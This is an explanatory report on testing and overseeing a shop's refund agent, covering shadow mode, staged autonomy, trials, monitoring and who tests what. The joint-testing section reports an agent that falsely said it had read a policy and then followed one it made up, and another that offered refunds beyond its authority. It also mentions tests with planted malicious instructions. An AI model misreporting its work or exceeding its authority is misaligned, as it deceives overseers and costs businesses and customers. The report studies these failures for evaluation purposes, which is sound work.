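Employees decide every request as before, and they shouldn't see the agent's proposals because these could influence their decisions. The agent's look-ups are real, but the harness intercepts any call that would change a record. It can then end the run, or return a fake confirmation so that the agent goes on to draft its message to the customer.

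GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, recommends saving each prediction when the system makes it, because reconstructing it from logs later is unreliable. It also recommends recording who made each correction. If an employee changes a refund because the customer sent a photo the next day, the agent's earlier proposal wasn't necessarily wrong.

This kind of preview tests the agent's judgment but not the payment call itself, which might lack a permission or go out twice. GitHub handles this by sending the same calls to a safe copy of the live system. The shop could likewise send its recorded refunds to the dummy payment system.

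Shadow mode also exposes problems that have little to do with the model. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, lists missing data, fragile connections between programs, needless escalations and hidden corrections by employees. At the shop, for example, staff may know that one courier's parcels always arrive a day after the recorded delivery date and correct for this in their heads. The agent would use the date in the database and refuse a customer who was still within the limit.

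What shadow mode can't show is how customers react to the agent, since they never hear from it.

### Suggestions that a person approves

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support desk that went through similar stages. The researchers recorded how operators worked, typically for a week or more, and trained a small model to predict the next action. The model then carried out harmless steps, such as opening a screen, while operators approved or corrected anything that affected a customer. A second model learned from those decisions to estimate whether an operator would accept an action. Next, the software carried out actions above a confidence threshold, but a person still checked each case before it closed. Whole sessions ran without an operator only after that stage.

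Operators accepted 91.7% of transfers to a colleague and 86.7% of clicks, but only 50.8% of messages to customers. A single acceptance rate would have hidden this difference. The refund agent might likewise be ready to choose the right order well before it is ready to write to customers.

A rejection doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejections and attributed 37.2% to operators' preferences or optional steps. The shop can separate these from real errors by having staff pick a reason whenever they reject a suggestion.

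The finished system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. That figure includes sessions that timed out because the customer didn't reply, and a later message counted as a new session. Some of those customers may have given up, so the shop should also count how many people come back about the same refund.

### Limited live action and wider release

For the third stage, the shop could let the agent decide refunds of up to $30 on its own. The software would pick 200 eligible requests a month at random, so that nobody can give the agent only easy ones, and staff would check each decision the next day. Even if every decision were a wrong payment, the shop would lose at most $6,000 a month. An agent with a true error rate of 3% would have about a 9% chance of making 12 or fewer errors in 600 requests, compared with 58% for an agent with a true error rate of 2%.

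*The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, along with dismissing employees and controlling safety systems. This rule of thumb doesn't distinguish a $20 refund from a $20,000 transfer. Still, the shop could reasonably keep payments in the approval stage permanently and automate only the look-ups and drafts, which may save most of the staff time.

An agent can be released more widely one kind of request at a time, for example late deliveries first and damaged goods later. Borovkov and colleagues trained and monitored separate models for each group of issues. Rare issues stayed in approval mode because there were too few examples to learn from. If a quality measure for one group crossed its limit, the software switched only that group back to approval mode, which also produced new corrections for retraining.

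### Agents in production in 2025

Many agents in real use have stayed close to the approval stage. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey replies from practitioners. Of those replies, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot phase, which the researchers together call deployed agents. The main figures come from different subsets of the data:

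| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey replies |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 survey replies |
| A model judges the output | 52% | the same 31 |
| Rules check the output | 42% | the same 31 |
| Team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviews |

Teams without a benchmark set (a curated list of tasks with expected outputs) relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Five teams had built their own sets, and four of those teams used existing material such as logs and support tickets. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some outputs. The judge rated its confidence in each answer. Experts reviewed the low-confidence answers, and a person also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

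The teams made their agents reliable mainly by restricting them. Some agents could only read data, others worked in a sandbox until their output passed a check, and 16 of the 20 followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance.

These percentages describe the people who answered and may not hold for agents in general. The researchers started with teams in their own professional network and found others from there, and they shared the survey largely through Berkeley events, a meetup and social networks. Most interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, which is why the 74% is based on 31 replies. Even if those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 59% to 89%. The study also has no comparison group of failed projects, so it can't establish that short runs or human checks made the agents succeed. Because Pan and colleagues collected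 the data between April and November 2025, agents built on current models may well run for longer.

### What an A/B test measures

An A/B test randomly assigns customers or requests to two versions of a service and compares the results. Researchers usually call a study a randomised trial when they randomly assign people or tasks to get the agent or not. In both cases, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in results doesn't come from staff giving the agent the simple cases.

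Borovkov and colleagues ran three such tests. In a one-week test with about 15,500 customers per group, staff time per customer fell from 227 seconds when people worked alone to 139 seconds, a 39% saving. The saving was only 16% compared with an older scripted chatbot. Removing the final human check cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds, or 20%, although the paper gives 25%. Operators who graded cases without knowing which version had handled them found no significant difference in correctness.

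These results depend not only on the agent but also on which suggestions staff accept, how well they take over failed cases and what they do with the time they save. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured that last effect in an August 2024 trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. They randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to supervise an agent on standard requests or to handle all requests themselves. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats went to the agent, but the supervising workers had more attention left for their other customers, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points on a five-point scale.

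A trial that randomly assigned chats instead of workers would probably have missed this gain. Each worker would have had chats in both groups, and the extra attention would have improved the comparison group too. The shop has few employees to divide into groups, but it could use the agent only in randomly chosen weeks to see how the agent affects the rest of their work.

Small differences in error rates need large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups with an average error rate $p$, each group needs roughly

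$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

requests. Telling a 3% error rate from a 4% one takes about 5,400 requests per group, or more than five months of the shop's entire volume. The shop can measure staff time much sooner.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known trial of this kind concerns programming, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it, so the trial measured the combined effect of access to AI and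 the developers' decisions about using it.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. Their misjudgment is of more lasting relevance, because an organization that relies on its staff's impressions of their own speed could make the same mistake.

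A larger trial began in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported in February that its results were unreliable. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (range 15% less to 9% more). Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thinks the true savings were larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't say how long each task had taken.

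METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When respondents instead estimated how much AI increased the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The two estimates can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small data set. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

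Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared two models using a policy change instead of random assignment. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua tracked 297 developers through the change. The share of their code changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with a range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

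The title overstates this evidence. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the authors had approved 95% themselves, and over 90% of all changes were already accepted before Fable 5 came out. A measure so close to its maximum has little room to show an improvement. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by the share of tickets closed, because staff eventually close nearly every ticket.

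Results also differ across other field experiments that randomly gave developers AI tools. They range from no significant change in accepted code to a significant increase, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout.

The shop should therefore run its comparison before employees come to depend on the agent. It can also have staff handle a random 5% of requests without the agent, so that it can still make a comparison a year later.

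### What users judge besides the result

Customers can give a service lower ratings even when it solves their problem. In the Taobao trial, ratings for requests assigned to the agent fell by 0.41 points, though customers were no more likely to get in touch again about the same issue. In chats that the agent finished without help, ratings fell by 0.86 points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the agent's communication style caused the drop. Only 17% of chats received a rating, so the shop shouldn't rely on ratings alone.

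Help from a person did little once the customer was frustrated. In chats that software transferred to a worker for this reason, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats that a person had handled throughout, and the rate of repeat contact was six percentage points higher. When the transfer happened because the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, the worker could usually rescue the chat. These comparisons used matched chats rather than random assignment, and the chats that ended in frustration may have been harder from the start. Even so, it makes sense for the refund agent to offer a person early, for example after the customer has repeated a question once.

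*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., ICLR 2026) studied how people judge agents on their own tasks. A user described a computer task, two anonymous agents attempted it on identical virtual machines, and the user watched recordings of both and chose the better agent. The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

Correct results mattered most to users, but they sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to correct its mistakes. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This is a correlation, and the number of questions may partly reflect how unclear the task was.

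The ranking differed from those on fixed benchmarks. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call other programs, solved 60.1% of tasks on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, but users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct. It often chose the wrong tool on everyday tasks, and the recording didn't show the errors this caused. All 12 agents are now old, and 821 of the users were paid participants, so the ranking matters less than the method. The shop could show customers' conversations to a few outsiders and ask which of two agents they would rather deal with.

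### When reviewers stop checking

Some experimental evidence supports the World Economic Forum's warning that reviewers tend to defer to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen with one button to accept and a long form to reject could easily produce the same behaviour.

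*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents make decisions faster than people can review them. Reviewers tire, approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work, long before a failure reveals the problem.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and presents this as a sign that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic had a reason to see the figure that way, because it was explaining why it had made a more autonomous mode the default. The approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review, because it also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the refund agent gets 4% of suggestions wrong and staff catch 80% of those errors, they will approve 96.8%. If it gets 10% wrong and they catch only 30%, they will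 approve 97%. The shop can distinguish these cases by using the planted errors from its plan.

Greater trust is reasonable if the agent's record supports it. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. The danger is that people check a better agent so much less carefully that more errors get through. Suppose an update cuts the refund agent's error rate from 8% to 4%, but staff relax and catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. The share of requests that reach customers with an error then rises from 1.6% to 2%.

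Staff could decide one request in 20 before they see the agent's suggestion. This keeps them in practice and gives the shop an independent decision to compare with the agent's.

### Monitoring the live agent

After the wider release, nobody checks most of the agent's decisions, so the shop has to choose which ones to review. Complaints and low confidence scores point to likely errors, but the shop needs a random sample of the other requests to estimate how common errors are among them. Suppose staff review all 100 suspicious requests in a month and find 12 errors, then review a random 100 of the other 1,900 and find one. Scaled up to all 1,900, that one error becomes about 19, so the estimated total is 31, or 1.6% of requests. This estimate has a standard error of about 19 errors, so the shop should combine several months of data before it draws conclusions.

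Some errors take time to appear. Pan and colleagues describe AI insurance agents whose developers learn about mistakes only through financial losses or delayed patient approvals. The shop can group requests by the week they arrived and wait before judging each group. If 60% of complaints normally arrive within seven days, a week-old group with 12 complaints will probably end up with about 20.

Complaints also reveal wrongly denied refunds much better than overpayments. A customer who wrongly gets no refund has every reason to complain, while one who gets $89 instead of $64 may keep quiet. If the agent becomes too generous, the complaint rate could therefore fall while the shop loses more money. The override rate, the share of decisions that staff change, has a similar weakness because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop checking its decisions.

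A useful alarm detects real changes in the complaint rate without going off every week. At 2,000 requests a month and a 3% complaint rate, the shop gets about two complaints a day. If complaints arrive independently, an alarm set at seven complaints in one day would go off by chance about once in 220 days. On average, it would detect a tripling of the rate within two or three days, but would take about a month to detect a 50% increase. A second alarm set at 22 complaints in a week would detect the 50% increase in about 16 days, but would give a false alarm about every 35 weeks. A single severe failure should stop the agent immediately.

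### Incident records and new test cases

When something goes wrong, the shop needs a record that someone else can understand six months later. One for an invented incident might contain:

- Event: the agent refunded $89 for an old kettle instead of $64 for the broken one.
- Discovery: an employee found it nine days later in the random sample. The customer hadn't complained.
- Evidence: the full trace, the order records before and after, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools.
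- Extent: a search of earlier traces found three more customers with the same error.
- Cause: the order look-up had started to leave out delivery dates for one courier.
- Response: the shop repaired the look-up, sent that courier's orders back to approval and decided not to reclaim the money.

A single report may be the first sign of a common fault, so it is important to look for similar cases. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an auditing system in which people continued to review every case, so each error came with a correct answer without extra work. Software grouped similar errors, and once a group had at least five cases, the developers changed one or two rules and tested the new version on past cases. This system ran on fixed rules without calling a language model. The shop's agent calls one, so the shop should run its whole regression set after each repair. It also shouldn't wait for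 five cases if the first one is severe.

Before repairing the fault, the shop should copy the failed request into the test environment and run the agent on it several times. If the agent fails there too, the test set lacked a case like this one, and the shop can add it along with a few variations. If the agent passes every time, the test environment probably differs from the live system in a way that affects the result. In this incident, the copied order database still had the courier's delivery dates, so extra test cases would not have revealed the fault until someone updated the copy.

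## How developers, adopters and outside evaluators divide the work

The shop could fix the courier's missing delivery dates because the order look-up was its own software. If the fault had been in the harness, the shop would have needed help from the agent developer, the company that built and sold the agent. If the fault had been in the model, both companies would have needed help from the model developer. The companies divide testing in a similar way because each can examine parts of the system that the others can't.

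### What each party knows and can change

The model developer has access to the training details, the model's activations and its early versions, so it can look for problems before anyone builds a product on the model. But it doesn't know that the shop lets the agent pay up to $100 or that one courier's dates are unreliable. The agent developer controls the harness and, if its contracts allow, collects traces from many customers, so it can notice that a double refund at one shop also happened at thirty others. The adopter has the real requests, the local rules and the best idea of how serious a mistake would be, and it decides how much authority the agent gets. An outside evaluator usually knows least about the particular agent, but it has seen other companies' agents fail and has less to gain from a good result.

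One company can hold several of these roles. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them, so it may see only part of what the agents do once configured.

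The World Economic Forum reported in its 2025 white paper that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within three years, but that most organisations were unsure how to evaluate them. Larsen concludes that developers, who know the system, and adopters, who have the data and know the work, often have to evaluate an agent together. This doesn't settle who writes the simulated customers or who pays for them. A reasonable rule is to give each test to the party that has the necessary information and can fix the problems the test finds. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) applies much the same rule to security, assigning each safeguard to whoever is best placed to anticipate and manage the risk.

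### Who runs which test

For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Test | Who leads | What the others hand over |
|---|---|---|
| General skill, resistance to planted instructions, internal signs of test awareness | Model developer | Traces of failures that seem to come from the model |
| Tool calls, tool faults, memory and long jobs in a simulated service | Agent developer | Exact model version and known limits; the shop's tool descriptions and typical requests |
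| Severity classes and pass marks | Adopter | Known weaknesses and earlier test results |
| Replayed requests, the random sample for release, a copy of the shop's systems | Adopter | A frozen version of the agent, with full traces |
| Regression tests | Whoever makes the change, then the adopter | Notice of the change, and the old version for comparison |
| Shadow mode, approved suggestions, live monitoring | Adopter | A setting that blocks all changes to records; live logs |
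| Hostile attacks, checks on the graders, checks on the developer's claims | Outside evaluator | Access to the test environment, prompts and traces; permission to attack |

The handover only works if the parties agree on its contents before they sign a contract. The shop should ask the agent developer for:

- Versions: the model, prompt, tools and settings, under one version number.
- Known limits: for example, that the agent reads blurred photos badly or has never handled a partial refund.
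- Test results: the cases, number of runs, grader and failures behind each score.
- Logs: every tool call and its result, in a form the shop can search and keep.
- Notice of changes: say 14 days, which leaves time to run the regression set and draw a fresh random sample.

The shop, in turn, should send failed cases back to the developer, with customers' details replaced, and tell the developer when its refund period changes.

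### The Forum's authorization record

In its May 2026 playbook, the World Economic Forum turns this exchange into a single document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Existing documents such as model cards and agent cards describe what a system can do. The profile also records what an organisation has authorised it to do in one particular workflow. If the shop used the same agent for refunds and supplier invoices, it would need two profiles. Each has seven sections, shown here with invented entries for refunds:

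| Section | Who leads | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Adopter | Decides refunds; sends warranty claims to staff |
| B. Operating context | Adopter, with IT and data staff | Email and chat; order database; payment system |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Deployment owner, with risk staff | Pays up to $100; anything above needs approval |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Engineers | The payment system rejects $101 without an approval code |
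| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Adopter, with developers and experts | At most 4 serious errors in 200 requests, no severe failure |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Operations staff | Complaint alarms; the courier incident |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Governance and risk staff | Review every six months and after any model change |

The parties fill in the profile over three phases. During design, they complete sections A to C, plan the controls and decide what evidence a release requires. During preparation, engineers build the controls and confirm that nobody can bypass them, testers run the evaluations, and the deployment owner and risk owner sign. After release, the operations staff record incidents and changes, and anything that alters the agent's scope, tools or authority can require the profile to be approved again.

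The developer supplies the agent card, intended uses, known limitations, training methods and safety assumptions, but the adopter leads on the evaluation evidence. That seems right, because a developer can't test whether an agent suits a policy the developer has never read.

When one agent calls another, the profile also sensibly limits the second agent to the permissions that both hold. For example, if a general support agent that may read orders but not pay refunds calls the refund agent, the refund agent must not pay one either. Otherwise a customer could get money through an agent that had no authority to give it.

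The Forum developed the playbook from meetings, workshops and interviews, and describes it as an early contribution. The playbook presents no trial in which companies with such a profile had fewer failures than companies without one. The contributors include employees of Microsoft, ServiceNow and Writer, which all sell agents. The many roles are hard to fill in a small company, where the person who wants the agent may also be the one who approves its risks. The Forum lets organisations scale the detail to the risk, but that doesn't give a small company a second person to review the risks.

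### What agent developers disclose

Adopters often cannot find a developer's test results. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and recorded 45 facts about each, using only public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections. Eight of the 45 concerned safety and evaluation. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries, or 56%. Information was missing most often for the agents that businesses build into their own workflows, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents.

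Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. They found documented outside testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Nine developers reported scores on capability benchmarks. Most safety documents covered the model alone, without its harness. The researchers count four agents with their own system cards, though they give the number as two in one case study.

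A business customer may instead get the kind of information HubSpot provides about Breeze. HubSpot lists security and privacy certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but it publishes neither the method nor the results of that test. The certifications may reassure the shop about how HubSpot protects data, but they don't measure how often an agent picks the wrong kettle.

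Missing documents don't prove that a developer skipped the tests, and some developers may show results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Fewer than a quarter of the companies responded when the researchers asked for corrections, and only four gave substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised agents, such as one that handles only refunds. It makes sense for adopters to ask for the results before buying and to treat a refusal as a reason to test more.

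### Adopters and outside testers in Singapore

Singapore has produced the most detailed public record of what happens when adopters hire outside testers. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the country's digital regulator IMDA, covers 17 applications and 16 specialist testing firms. Each application was live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. The organisers didn't ask for test results, so the pilot provides evidence about how testing works but not about how good the applications were.

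Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. For 13 of the 17 applications, participants struggled to find or generate suitable test data. For five, confidentiality, privacy or security rules were an obstacle, and for four, the testers couldn't see enough of the steps inside the application.

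At Changi General Hospital, a model summarised medical reports and recommended when patients should come back for checks. The hospital started by comparing the final output with an expert's answer. With access to the model's intermediate steps, the testing firm Softserve also checked the facts the model had extracted, then ran them through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. Testers could then trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline, and ordinary code could do both checks without a model judge.

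Only three of the 17 applications had an agentic workflow, so the hours are probably a low estimate for agents. Five of the companies listed as deployers also intended their applications for business clients, which makes them closer to agent developers than to adopters like the shop.

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. The latest group included a hiring agent and an accounting app with autonomous agents.

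In a separate trial, Google and Singapore's government agencies tested agents that operate a computer for about four months from August 2025. The agents did three jobs: checking government websites, testing chatbots for safety and helping people apply for social assistance. The website checker found dead pages and filler text that the testers had planted, a method other adopters can copy. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore describes the outcomes as promising, but Google had an interest in the result, and the agency's summary gives no success rates, so adopters can't tell from it how many mistakes to expect.

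### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have no agent to sell, but their experience shows how hard independent testing is. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of an international network of AI safety institutes and government offices tested agents. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

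To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page. Others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one passed 23%.

These figures aren't rates of dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. The harness was simple and had few safeguards, and each model was run only once in each language. With 156 tasks, the standard error for one language is about four percentage points. Seah and colleagues treat the method as their main subject. Their two model judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and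 the language, and were usually more lenient.

The Korean and Singaporean institutes then tried to build more realistic tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios, including one with a refund agent. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with three models, for 660 runs in total. They agreed on the tasks and main settings but used their own harnesses and test environments. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe was:

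| Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 39% | 8% |
| B (large, open) | 14% | 3% |
| C (small, open) | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but model A did almost five times as well in Singapore. The institutes attribute the difference to their set-ups and harnesses. If two cooperating government bodies can get such different results on shared scenarios, an outside tester that uses its own harness can't tell the shop what error rate to expect. Its results may still help the shop choose between models.

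An agent can also look safe because it didn't get far enough to do harm. For example, if it never sends an email, it can't leak anything in one. The institutes therefore excluded safety conditions that a run never reached. For model C, they excluded 26% of the conditions in Singapore and 82% in Korea.

An agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy but reported that it had read it, then followed a policy it had made up. That failure would matter at any shop. In another run, a delivery assistant offered a customer refunds it had no power to give.

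### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A shop that builds its own agent can be both.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, make it log events, design it so that people can oversee it, and give deployers instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the handover list above. The World Economic Forum suggests that sections of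 its profile can serve as evidence of compliance, for example with the Act's rule on human oversight.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Guides written before the amendments may give an old date, so companies should check the current text of the Act.

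An agent that refunds kettles is not normally high-risk under the Act, but its provider must still ensure that customers are told they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and business platforms generally left disclosure to the companies using them. The shop should check who displays the notice.

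In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The World Economic Forum draws on it for guidance on clear roles and oversight throughout a system's life. The Forum also cites NIST on testing under realistic conditions, with evidence tied to a particular version of the system. In its 2026 notice on agent security, NIST asked the public for information and imposed no duties on adopters.

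Singapore's IMDA has issued a framework specifically for AI agents, addressed both to organisations that build them and to those that use someone else's. The deploying organisation remains accountable for what its agents do but should agree on responsibilities with the other companies involved, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May 2026 update added practices for third-party agents and for systems of several agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* announced that separate guidelines for testing agents were being prepared.

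### Incentives, skills and money

A developer has good reason to find faults before its customers do, but also to publish only the flattering results. It can make its system look better without falsifying anything, by choosing the harness, the number of runs and the date of the test. The adopter can limit this by drawing its own random sample and setting the pass mark beforehand. An outside evaluator paid by the developer has a milder conflict of interest, because the developer may not hire it again after a bad result. It is better for the adopter to pay, or for the contract to require that the adopter receive every result.

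Many adopters can't judge whether the testing they pay for is any good. In the pilot's report, the co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. An adopter that accepted this figure would have only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, assuming the prompts are independent. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

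Singapore now accredits AI testing firms, which should help buyers who can't judge a tester's competence themselves. The AI Verify Foundation has approved a first group under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which charges firms no fee and requires them to renew after 12 months. Accreditation covers a firm's competence in a stated type of test and doesn't certify the systems it tests. Each assessment also excludes later changes, differences in deployment and risks from connections to other companies' systems. These often cause problems for agents, so the buyer still has to test them.

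A test that takes 50 to 100 hours costs $7,500 to $15,000 at an invented rate of $150 an hour. On the earlier invented figures, a refund costs $7.20 when staff handle it and $2.83 when the agent does and an employee reviews it. The agent therefore saves $8,740 a month on 2,000 requests, which covers the cost of the test within two months. A shop with 200 requests a month would need between nine and 17 months, and the agent would probably have changed by then.

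### Secrets, customer data and contracts

Trade secrets make agents harder to test. A developer may refuse to show its agent's prompts because a competitor could copy them. In the pilot, confidentiality rules sometimes kept testers from accessing the prompts, the data or even the application, and some testers were reluctant to reveal their own methods. An evaluator who can't see the prompts can still send the agent requests and check the end state, but will find failures harder to explain. A confidentiality agreement that lets the evaluator read the prompts and publish the method and scores would often be enough.

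When a test uses customer data, it is often safer to run the test where the data is held. The shop could run the evaluator's program inside its own network and send back only the scores. This takes preparation. Most testers in the pilot used their own platforms and found them hard to install at the deployer's site in the time available. In at least two cases, the deployer instead gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the application for use before release.

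A contract can forbid a test that an adopter needs. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and an AI provider's terms may prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, such as those a simulated fraudster makes. The agent developer may be unable to waive that rule if it comes from the model developer. The shop should therefore get written permission from both developers to run hostile tests and use outside testers, along with the right to keep its traces after the contract ends. Public reporting schemes are only a partial substitute. Staufer and colleagues found them for 18 of 30 agents, but such schemes mainly deal with security flaws, not errors such as a wrongly refused refund.

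### Failures that belong to no single party

The double refund after a time-out can also happen without a mistake by the model, if the harness repeats the payment automatically. The model developer tested how the model responds to time-outs, but here the model never encounters one. The agent developer tested the retry with a dummy payment system that rejects duplicates. The real payment system accepts duplicates unless each request carries an identifying number, as its manual explains. The customer gets a $128 refund for a $64 kettle, although each company's tests passed.

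Staufer and colleagues warn that layers of suppliers can leave nobody clearly responsible. When a business assembles an agent on a platform, the platform provider can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the model.

Someone has to test the whole chain, and usually only the adopter can. It also makes sense for the adopter to answer to the customer, who has no contract with the model developer. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot. But the adopter shouldn't have to bear every loss caused by parts it can't inspect. The contracts can specify who investigates first, how quickly each supplier must provide its logs, and how the companies share the cost while the cause is unknown. It is less clear how existing law would divide the liability. A legal working group in Singapore published a discussion paper on the question in May 2026.

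### Should adopters share a testing body?

Many adopters run similar agents on the same few models, so separate tests repeat a lot of work. Suppose 50 small shops use the same refund agent, and a full test takes 80 hours: 60 for the common product and 20 for each shop's own rules and records. If the shops split the common part, each pays for about 21 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $3,200 instead of $12,000, and the shop with 200 requests a month would recover the cost in under four months.

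A shared body could also afford specialists, keep a secret set of test cases and demand documents that one small customer would never get. After seeing a fault at three shops, it could recognize that the fault affects all 50. Staufer and colleagues point out that the industry's dependence on a few model families simplifies evaluation in this respect, but also means one bad model update can affect a large share of agents at once.

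The main objection is that a common test can't cover what differs between adopters, and the Korean and Singaporean results suggest that these differences can be large. A shop might see a good score from a respected body and skip its own tests. Developers would also have a strong incentive to tune their agents to a test that every buyer consults. If the body's answer key contained an error, 50 shops would rely on it instead of one. Funding is awkward too, because the agent developers who can best afford to support such a body also have the most to gain from influencing it.

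A common method would avoid some of these problems because each adopter could apply it to its own cases. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI that covers benchmarks and adversarial testing (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). But small adopters may still lack the staff to apply it.

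On balance, sharing makes most sense for tests whose results don't depend on the adopter, such as whether the harness pays twice after a time-out or whether one customer's notes can reach another. The adopters should jointly pay for the body that runs these tests. It should publish its methods, replace its secret cases regularly and report failures by type, so that each shop can weigh them by its own costs. Each shop should remain responsible for the random sample of its own requests and for deciding whether to let the agent spend the shop's money.
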